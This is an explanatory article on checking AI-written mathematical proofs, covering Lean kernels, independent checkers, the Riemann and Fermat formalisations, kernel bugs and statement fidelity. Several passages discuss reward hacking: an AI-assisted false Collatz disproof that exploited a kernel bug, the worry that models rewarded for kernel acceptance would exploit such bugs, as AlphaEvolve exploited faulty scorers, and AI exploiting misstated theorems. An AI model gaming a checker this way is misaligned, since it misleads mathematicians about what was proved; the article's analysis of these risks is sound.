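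AI tools therefore helped readers find serious problems in a very long document within hours. This was a favourable case, because a single missing step shows that a proof is incomplete. To accept a finished 940-page proof, a reviewer would have to find no errors anywhere in it, and people would need some reason to think the reviewer would have found any that existed.

### Did AI models avoid long proofs because they couldn't check them?

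Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who checked the unit distance disproof, thought that this difficulty explained why AI models had not yet written long, complicated proofs. "The ability to check correctness is not yet there," he said in an interview that the investment firm a16z (2026) publicised on 1 September. Litt said that a model asked whether its own short proof is correct will often answer no, but that it may not detect that a very long proof is wrong. He suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had produced more solutions than they had released and weren't sure whether some of the solutions were right.

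Litt's example was an 800-page AI-written manuscript that claimed to prove resolution of singularities in positive characteristic, a famous open problem in algebraic geometry. He had not read it or found an error, but he was certain it was wrong. It would have been a major result, he was sure no person had read it, and he thought no model could check it.

Simple arithmetic supports his caution. Suppose that only one in 1,000 attempts at a hard problem is correct. Given 1,000 attempts, a reviewer that wrongly accepts 5% of flawed proofs would pass about 50 of them, along with at most one correct proof. The trained version of OSVerify accepted 38% of the flawed solutions in FirstProof-Eval, and at that rate about 380 flawed proofs would pass. A company would need a much better check to tell which proof, if any, was correct, and longer proofs would make that check more expensive.

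Litt's claim that AI could not produce long proofs was soon out of date. On 20 November, less than three months after the interview, Alpöge released the Riemann proof that he had produced with Claude, which runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's kernel checked every step, so nobody had to rely on a model's opinion of whether the proof was correct. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September also came with a Lean version. In October, an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros of the zeta function stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Human experts worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

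Litt's explanation has held up better than his claim about what AI could do. The mistakes in the OpenAI preprints and the Manin paper show that AI reviewers still missed errors in ordinary written proofs, and the longest new proof relied on Lean instead. But the Riemann proof is weak evidence that checking was the only obstacle. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, so his expertise may have mattered as much as Lean.

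## Does a proof assistant make the length of a proof irrelevant?

When Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he had not yet mastered all of it himself, and the Lean and Mathlib communities still certified it within a day. They could do this because Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every step of a proof, however many there are. A three-line example shows how:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
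  have hq : q := h.right
  And.intro hq h.left
```

The first line introduces two statements, p and q, and a proof h that both are true (∧ means "and"). It also gives the goal, which is to prove q ∧ p. The second line takes the right half of h, a proof of q, and names it hq. The third line combines hq with the left half of h, a proof of p.

The kernel checks this by comparing *types*. Every object in Lean has a type, which says what kind of object it is. For example, the number 3 has the type of natural numbers, and a proof of p has type p. Lean's definition of "and" includes a function, And.intro, that turns a proof of a and a proof of b into a proof of a ∧ b. Since hq has type q and h.left has type p, the third line has type q ∧ p. This matches the goal, so the kernel accepts the proof. If h.left came first, the result would have type p ∧ q, and the kernel would reject it even though the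 two statements are obviously equivalent.

A proof assistant's kernel checks every step of a proof, however long the proof is. When a proof cites an earlier theorem, the kernel uses only the theorem's statement, because it checks that theorem's proof separately. In the error model for referees, more errors survive in longer proofs because referees miss a share of them. A kernel that works correctly misses none, so a proof of ten million steps is as trustworthy as a proof of ten. If the kernel has a bug, a longer proof has more chances to trigger it.

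People rarely write every step themselves. They use *tactics*, small programs that look for the steps, or have an AI model write the code. Neither has to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. A reader can trust the proof without reading it, but still has to know which statement it proves and which axioms it assumes. Lean can list the axioms. Most proofs use at most three standard ones, and any gap the author has left with the placeholder "sorry" appears in the list as an extra axiom.

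### Long proofs still take time and memory

Lean can export a proof as one long list of definitions, statements and proofs so that other programs can check it. A longer list generally takes longer to check. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a checker called con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads (streams of work that a computer runs at once). The Riemann proof has about seven times as many lines. The same checker took 195 seconds on 64 threads to check it, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). That is about 16 times as much thread time, although the tests may have run on different machines and threads spend part of their time waiting.

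The number of lines is only a rough guide to checking time, because a single line can require a lot of computation. Suppose a proof needs the fact that 1,000,003 is prime. One line can tell the kernel to confirm that the number passes a test for primes. The simplest test divides by every number from 2 to 1,000, which takes 999 divisions. For a prime just above a trillion, the line would be only slightly longer, but the test would need about a million divisions. A line could even require a calculation that no computer could finish, and the kernel would then give no answer rather than a wrong one. In the Riemann proof, five files contained calculations that exceeded the default step limit of lean4lean, a checker written by Mario Carneiro. They passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

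Compiling the source code takes much longer than checking the export, because Lean has to run all the tactics again. Jay (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that compiling the Riemann code took 21 hours on a powerful Amazon server. The checker nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 threads. It checked nearly 900 definitions and theorems a second.

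Memory may become a bigger obstacle than time. The Riemann export is 61.6 gigabytes, and con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory to check it, several times what an ordinary laptop has. De Moura, who created Lean, writes that one project already exceeds 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. If the Riemann proof's time and memory figures grew in proportion to length, con-leche could check a billion lines in just over three hours but would need almost three terabytes of memory. De Moura says the current way of running outside checkers does not scale to such sizes. Lean's developers are working on more compact exports and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

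### Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Until recently, most of the effort in a formal proof went into writing it. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. *Autoformalisation*, in which an AI system translates informal mathematics into a formal language, has reduced this work. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. used AI to formalise the prime number theorem, but according to Hales, people had to step in whenever the system got stuck.

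Six months later, formalising a proof took less human work. In 2024 mathematicians had begun to formalise Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions, writing a detailed plan and translating part of the proof themselves. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that Math Inc.'s system Gauss then helped to finish the work in five days, and that the larger proof for 24 dimensions took two weeks. Hales adds that the 24-dimensional proof first had about 500,000 lines, which later pruning reduced to about 200,000.

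On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days as 13 million lines of Lean. Comparing this with 20 work-years for the Kepler conjecture exaggerates the fall in cost, because 11 days is elapsed time and leaves out the cost of computing. The number of lines is also a poor measure of progress, since AI systems tend to write far more code than they need. But a project on this scale would previously have taken a team of specialists years.

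Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He ran it in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory, he writes on Xena, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there. Buzzard didn't have to read 13 million lines, but he needed a computer that few mathematicians have. The company whose work he was checking had lent him that computer, although anyone with enough computing power could repeat the test.

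### What Alpöge released

The Fermat project translated a proof that people already knew. On 20 November Alpöge released a new proof and its Lean code together, with only a four-page note to explain it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, counts 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. The code has almost no comments. One short file defines four statements about Dirichlet L-functions, and another proves them and the Riemann hypothesis by citing theorems from the rest of the archive.

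The proof's central and hard estimate is an upper bound on a certain sum over primes, on ranges from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large Y. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* explains that a zero to the right of the line would push the sum above this bound, so there can be no such zero. Zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so none can lie to the left either.

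Alpöge describes the argument as descended from Stepanov's, which proved a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis using functions that vanish many times at the same point. Repeated vanishing has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X.

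Alpöge released only the Lean code because he thought it would be inappropriate to post a "massive unreadable travesty" of a paper. He joked in a footnote that he had amused himself by producing a prose version longer than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore, when Alpöge corrected the figure to 60,000 on 23 November, he added that he had made the proof as long as possible, since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and bet that most of it was unnecessary. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom found the length more surprising than the claim itself.

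### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the first checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The table shows what he had recorded by 22:05 UTC on the day of the release.

| Check | Finished on 20 November (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | 16:43 | No errors |
| Running every file through Lean's own kernel | About 18:17 | All accepted |
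| nanoda on the full export | 19:05 | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche on the full export | 21:19 | Accepted after 195 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche's comparison of the five theorems with the intended statements | 21:19 | All five matched |
| lean4lean on every file | About 21:55 | All accepted, five of them after he raised the step limit |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels on the full export | Still running | No result yet |
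| Comparator, Lean's tool for checking submitted proofs | Still running | Statements and axioms had passed, kernels unfinished |

Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones. If someone had altered those files, a theorem could have looked right but used a different definition of the zeta function. The comparison guards against the same trick by starting from a separate file, which contains the five statements without their proofs and relies only on Mathlib, and confirming that the submitted code proves exactly those statements.

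The versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 declined the proof because they didn't support one of the types it used, not because they found an error. A newer version of con-leche supported the type and accepted the proof.

The Lean and Mathlib communities published their certification at 13:55 UTC on 21 November. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export, and con-ron had accepted it as well. Lean source code can run programs while it compiles, and a malicious program could tamper with the results, so the checkers worked on the export, which contains nothing that can run.

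Rubinstein finished his own checks the same day on computers at the University of Waterloo, where nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results depended on.

The communities' statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reports that the default and paranoid kernels had not finished checking it by the morning of 22 November. The communities may have been counting the earlier run through every file. Comparator's kernel checks were also unfinished, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for them. None of these reports gives a final result for the unfinished runs on the original code. A rejection would have been very surprising, since Lean's kernel had already accepted every file and four other checkers had accepted the whole proof. The slow checks did finish on a shorter version of the proof, which appeared a few days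 later.

### 76,000 lines instead of 17 million

Alpöge had predicted that others would greatly simplify the argument, "likely immediately". Volunteers began by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use, but Jay reports that this removed only about 8% of the lines and that the trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the final argument accounted for 6.6% of the proof. The rest built the tools that argument needed, including much established mathematics that Mathlib lacked and that an ordinary paper would cite.

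On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a complete rewrite in two versions, one of about 300,000 lines with explanations for human readers and one of about 76,000 lines. The shorter version compiles in one to two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, so many more people can check it themselves. Rubinstein reported the next day that it proved exactly the same five statements. In his test, Comparator ran for five hours, and all six of its kernels accepted the proof, including the default and paranoid ones. He could not use a sandbox on his cluster, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

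Jay estimates that the 76,000 lines might correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming that the original would fill 250,000 pages. With Alpöge's corrected figure of 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310 pages. This is probably too low, because the shorter code likely contains more mathematics per line.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

All these checks assume that the kernels are correct. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026)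 explains what happened.

The bug concerned *nested inductive types*. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its members. For instance, one can define a family tree as a person and a list of smaller family trees. This definition is nested because it refers to family trees inside another type, the list. To handle such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. When it did this, it dropped any parameter that the definition listed but didn't use, so it never checked what the author had put there. Someone could exploit the gap to prove a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the kernel could then have accepted a proof of anything.

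An author writing ordinary Lean could not have done this by accident, because Lean's front end, which processes source code, would have caught the faulty definition. The exploit had to send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura argues that the kernel must catch such errors without help, because an attacker can always bypass the front end. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

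Nanoda missed the error because of an unrelated bug of its own, which Bailey's project had fixed a week before the report. The older version also accepted the part of the disproof that Lean's kernel never examined, but an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar, who had used AI to produce the disproof, thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

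Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for similar mistakes with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The system found several more in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

### Do independent checkers help?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. He compares storing complete proofs for other programs to check with towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start either. In the design Robin Milner introduced in the 1970s, only a small set of functions can create theorems, so the system doesn't need to keep the proofs. Paulson thinks systems that store proofs also tend to put too much into the kernel, where a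 bug can do the most damage.

Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught the additional bugs. This partly answers Paulson, though people had found those bugs by looking for them, not by finding a false proof that had been published. Storing proofs also helped in the Riemann case, where Sutherland could put the whole proof online as a compressed file of 7.7 gigabytes, and anyone with a large enough computer could check it with a program of their choice. Paulson's point about complexity still stands, and Lean's developers are simplifying the kernel.

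Even when two checkers have unrelated bugs, someone who can try many proofs may find an invalid one that both accept, as the Collatz disproof shows. The risk is greater when one checker copies another's design. Lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for inductive types was translated from the kernel's.

### A checker with its own proof

More checkers make it harder to get a false proof accepted, but don't rule it out. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a checker that could be shown never to accept a false proof. His first attempt, which he began with Claude on 30 July, used set theory to justify every step of each proof a second time. Breitner says it handled a large part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

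Con-leche avoids the extra work because its proof of correctness covers every step it could take. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof interprets each Lean type as a set and each object of that type as a member of that set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, so a proof of one would have to be a member of a set with no members. Con-leche therefore can't accept a proof of a contradiction, provided the set theory behind this interpretation is consistent. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make some such assumption unavoidable.

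Lean's official kernel checks the proof that con-leche is correct, which is somewhat circular. If that kernel had an undiscovered bug, it might have accepted a faulty proof. But for a false theorem to get through, Claude's proof would have had to exploit the bug, and con-leche would also need to be faulty.

Con-leche could also give a wrong answer if there were a bug in its compiler, which translates it into machine instructions, or in the routines it uses when running. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a verification tool to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions depend on different compilers and routines, so they are unlikely to share such a bug.

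*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presents a nonsensical proof of the theorem, only a few lines long, that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct because of a bug discovered that summer. The bug was outside the kernel, in a function for extracting part of a piece of text, and Ilunga's team found it while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The Riemann code was compiled with the same version of Lean. This would be more worrying if compilation were the only evidence for the proof, but Nanoda, which is written in Rust, doesn't use the faulty function, and Sutherland built his copy of con-leche with a later version of Lean.

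### Have AI systems exploited these bugs on their own?

The Collatz disproof showed that someone working with AI could get a false proof past the kernel. As AI systems write longer proofs, some people worry that a system might look for a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner wrote on 3 December that he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts in which people made it look as if one had. Kumar had AI assistance with the disproof, but that doesn't show that the model looked for a bug without being asked.

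Breitner's observation is reassuring but limited, because it would not include an exploit that nobody has noticed. Selsam's search showed that AI systems can find such bugs. A company that rewarded a model whenever Lean's kernel accepted a proof would also give the model an incentive to exploit them, much as AlphaEvolve exploited its faulty scoring programs.

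## What is left for people to check once the machine accepts a proof?

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, people know that a particular formal statement follows from the axioms. They still have to check *statement fidelity*, which is whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem on Xena fails this check because it lets a, b and c be 0. Excluding only the case where all three are 0 would not fix it, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The statement must require a and b to be positive.

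That version is false, so a sound checker accepts no proof of it and it could do little harm. A misstatement is more dangerous when it makes a theorem easier to prove. For example, the Erdős–Straus conjecture states that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n is the sum of three fractions 1/x, 1/y and 1/z, where x, y and z are positive whole numbers. For n = 5, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. If someone writes this in Lean and declares every quantity to be a natural number, Lean rounds each quotient down, so 4/n becomes 0 for every n above 4, and 1/2 becomes 0 too. Setting x, y and z to 2 then gives 0 = 0 + 0 + 0, and the cases n = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. The kernel would rightly accept a proof of a few lines, but that proof would not establish the conjecture.

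Specialists can overlook such details too. The zeta function is undefined at s = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version takes an arbitrary one there. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that David Loeffler first announced did not exclude s = 1. Loeffler and Stoll recount that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg then pointed out that if the arbitrary value happened to be 0, the function would have a zero off the critical line, and the formal hypothesis would be trivially false.

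The value was an unplanned result of an earlier step in the construction, where Lean treats 1/0 as 0. A delicate calculation showed that it was about −0.98, so the statement had been correct all along. Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI system could exploit this kind of oversight and leave mathematicians believing that it had settled a conjecture.

### How much does a reader have to check?

The formal Riemann hypothesis is a short definition. It relies on Mathlib's zeta function, which took thousands of lines to construct, but a reader can trust that function without following the construction. Only one function equals the series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s is above 1 and is differentiable at every complex number except 1. Once Lean has checked that Mathlib's function has both properties, it must be the zeta function everywhere except possibly at 1, where the properties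 don't determine its value. The statement had been in Mathlib for more than a year before Alpöge had a proof, so he could not have adjusted it to suit his argument.

The formal version of the Hodge conjecture that Buzzard describes takes much more reading, because Mathlib still lacks some of the concepts involved and the statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

His other example is the classification of the finite simple groups, whose human proof spans hundreds of articles. Axiom Math, an AI company, recently announced a formal proof of it. The statement takes up five lines, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. (This figure may not be comparable to the 10,000 lines for the Hodge conjecture, which may include proofs that a reader could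 skip.) Many of the definitions describe the *sporadic groups*, 26 exceptional cases that belong to no general family. Most of these groups are not yet in Mathlib, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's versions carefully.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system proved it. Many possible mistakes would make the statement false, and so impossible to prove. For example, if the code described the smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, incorrectly, the real M₁₁ would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false. The proof is much weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier. If the definition of "simple" were too strict, there would be fewer groups to classify. An unnecessary extra entry in the list might also go unnoticed.

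People can catch some of these mistakes without reading every line, by proving known facts about the definitions. For example, M₁₁ has 7,920 elements, and a wrong definition would probably give a different number. People can also prove that two independent formal statements of the same claim are equivalent. Loeffler and Stoll mention an earlier formal version of the Riemann hypothesis that uses a different function, but they had not tried to compare it with theirs.

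Formal proof therefore removes only part of the extra work of checking a new result. Alpöge's chain of theta lifts may be new, but someone who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true doesn't need to understand theta lifts, because they don't appear in the statement. When the statement itself uses new concepts, people still have to understand their definitions. The hard part of Sucharit Sarkar's problem in First Proof was understanding a newly defined object, and a Lean proof would leave most of that work undone.

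### OpenAI's 722 papers

People had many more statements to check after 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 papers written by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI described 63% of these 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. The rest were general proofs, which people usually can't check by testing a single object.

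OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. An expert can easily spend longer than that reading a paper carefully.

Published counts of how many results came with Lean code differ. Buzzard puts it at around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, but he also refers to 290 theorems with code. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, which would be about 156 if they were counting the 372 problems, as the context suggests, or 303 if they were counting papers. The counts probably differ partly because one problem can have several papers and "some Lean code" is a looser category than a complete certificate. Buzzard also wrote a month later, and OpenAI had said it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them. By his figure, more than half of the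 papers still had no Lean code, and the README in OpenAI's repository warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three came with Lean code. Trying to formalise the argument would probably have exposed the error, because the kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

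Lean code did not guarantee that anyone had checked the main result, either. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for instance, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that has been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, though Buzzard still considers that corollary impressive. theHigherGeometer believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a problem in topology, also does not state the paper's main theorem.

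OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company released whatever it had ready. Roughly one in eight of these theorems had not been proved in Lean, although readers could easily take "comes with Lean code" to mean that they all had. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements of the others matched the papers. Buzzard wrote in November that people had still not checked this systematically, though he had no reason to expect the checks to fail.

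### A verified theorem with an unverified proof

Even when the formal statement is right, Lean may have checked a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues trace this to how AI systems usually produce formal proofs. A system starts with a formal statement and a written proof, drafts Lean code and revises it until the kernel accepts it. Nothing requires the code to follow the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from that proof, as the chatbot did when it corrected the faulty factorisation of the cubic polynomial.

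The researchers found a less obvious mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. OpenAI described its Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its paper. One lemma in the paper concerns the equation Nφ = F, where N is a combination of derivatives, F is a given smooth function that repeats in two directions, and φ is the solution. The lemma limits the size of φ and its first m derivatives in terms of the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires the first m + 5.

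The Lean proof needs an extra derivative because it adds up the same series in a different way. Both proofs write F as a sum of waves. The more derivatives F has, the smaller its high-frequency waves must be, and each derivative gains one power of the frequency. Solving for φ loses one power. The paper assumes four extra derivatives, which leaves three powers, so a wave of frequency r contributes at most about 1/r³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near r is roughly proportional to r, so together they contribute at most about 1/r². The sum of 1/r² over all r is finite, so three powers are enough. The Lean proof uses a series that needs four, so it has to assume one more derivative.

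This calculation suggests that the lemma in the paper is correct. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is wrong, and they accept that Lean has established the main theorem. But a mathematician who cites the sharper bound in later work is relying on the written argument, which Lean hasn't checked. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such papers need the same peer review as any other.

Finding these mismatches by hand was slow and delicate, but AI can help. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about this lemma, it identified the missing derivative and the lines of code responsible in under four minutes. They had already told it where to look, so the test is weak evidence of how well a model would search the whole paper.

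### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. In their summary, faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem. They illustrate this with an imaginary textbook whose author chooses a polynomial p and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

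The algebra is trivial, but it only makes sense if n exists. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution whatever n is, so no n fits the definition. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation would set n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean would accept the result.

To translate such a passage faithfully, a system has to determine whether there is an n for which the equation has no solution. Suppose it had an oracle that solves the halting problem. It could use the oracle to determine whether the equation has a solution for any given n, because a program that tries all possible values halts exactly when a solution exists. The system could check 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found an n with no solution, but if every n has one, the search would never end. The theorem shows that when there are at least nine variables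 besides n, no procedure can always decide the question, even with such an oracle. The researchers then construct similar examples that stay undecidable even with more powerful oracles.

The proof is rigorous, but it doesn't show that AI systems will fail to translate ordinary mathematics. It applies to a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or the answer that no translation is possible. A system that can answer "I can't tell", or ask the author what was meant, could avoid every mistranslation. The theorem also concerns the hardest cases in an infinite family. Similarly, engineers can prove that particular programs are safe even though the halting problem is undecidable in general.

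The textbook example also has a gap, because its author never shows that n exists. A careful referee would notice this and ask for a proof. A translator could do the same, or it could state the existence of n as an explicit assumption. Bastounis and colleagues plan to describe more trustworthy translators in later articles.

Their practical evidence is more worrying than the theorem. In spring 2026 Meta said it had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations. One Lean user who looked at the code said he could not find a single accurate statement in a book for which Meta reported translating 56% of the target statements. Another found that the system had succeeded in algebraic geometry only where Mathlib already contained the result. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems. These forum comments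 cover only parts of the collection, but they are a reason to be cautious about leaving the faithfulness check to AI alone.

### Can a proof count if nobody can read it all?

Suppose people have checked the statement and several kernels have accepted the proof. Long before Lean existed, philosophers began to argue about what is still missing. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and used a computer to check them.

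In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians expect a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can go through all of it and see that it works. Nobody could do this with Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem. Anyone who accepts the theorem because of the computer's work therefore relies partly on evidence that the machine ran correctly, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing the concept of proof.

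Thomas Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so brilliant that other Martians came to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. We have much better grounds for trusting a computer than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but like them we accept a step we haven't followed.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a similar view of Lean in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but says this is basically an appeal to authority and that he does not *know* they are true until he has studied them himself. He argues that mathematicians learn by trying to refute a claim. For example, anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can't. Readers who rely on a certificate get the conclusion without this experience.

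Friedman sets a high standard, since mathematicians often cite theorems whose proofs they have never studied. Few who use the classification of the finite simple groups, for example, have read more than a fraction of its proof. They rely on other people's judgment. Relying on a Lean proof is safer, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. Repeating it addresses doubts about whether the theorem is true, but not Friedman's point about learning.

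In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy over the four colour theorem came from people's desire to understand why it was true, and had little to do with doubts about its truth. In a passage that Tao quotes, Thurston measures mathematicians' success by "whether what we do enables people to understand" mathematics and think about it more clearly.

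Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of results about foliations, a topic in geometry, and other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He thought they left because he had given them finished theorems but little of the thinking behind them, not because the subject was exhausted. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into sharing his way of thinking, and many others joined in.

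### Tao's five stages

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao describes five stages that a solution goes through before it becomes part of mathematics. He starts from the goal of solving as many problems as possible and repeatedly asks what that goal leaves out. The table applies his stages to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

| Stage | The Riemann proof at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone finds a proof | Alpöge released it on 20 November |
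| Others verify it | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day |
| Someone explains it clearly | Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, and Sernau's team had released a version of the code with explanations |
| Other mathematicians absorb and accept it | Readers were still working out the structure of the argument |
| It becomes part of the standard theory, in its best form | Not started |

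Tao expects AI to speed up the early stages much more than the later ones, so proofs will pile up faster than people can verify, explain, referee or absorb them. He calls this *proof abundance* or "proof indigestion". The Erdős problems website, which collects open questions posed by Paul Erdős, already has dozens of AI-written submissions. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number have no expert volunteer to check them. The last stage, absorption, takes longest, and Tao considers it the most valuable because many applications become possible only once mathematicians have fully absorbed a theory. He adds that AI systems learned their mathematics from the results of this slow work.

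Tao therefore proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Under this rule, a proof that nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. Alpöge had not mastered all of his own proof when he released the code, so it would have failed this test, at least at first. But he chose not to release a paper, which fits the rule better.

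Calling a proof "incomplete" is debatable when several kernels have accepted it. The proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true. Tao's rule makes more sense as a judgment about what journals should publish, since editors and referees have limited time.

### Can the explanation come later?

People can use a certified result without understanding its proof. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for primes that was guaranteed to be right only if the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis held for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's proof covers those functions, so anyone can now rely on the test. Many other published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption. Even Bastounis and colleagues agree that true-or-false answers can be useful.

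Such answers also take much less time to produce than they used to. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours of work, whereas OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The estimate relies on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as long to formalise as a page of an undergraduate textbook, and the 17 hours don't account for how many computers were running. If the guess were ten times too high, the estimate for formalising by hand would still be 13,280 hours.

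A certificate can also make people more willing to work on explaining a proof. Experts spent years on Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture without knowing whether it contained a valid argument. People reading the Riemann code know that the argument works, and within days some of them had greatly shortened it.

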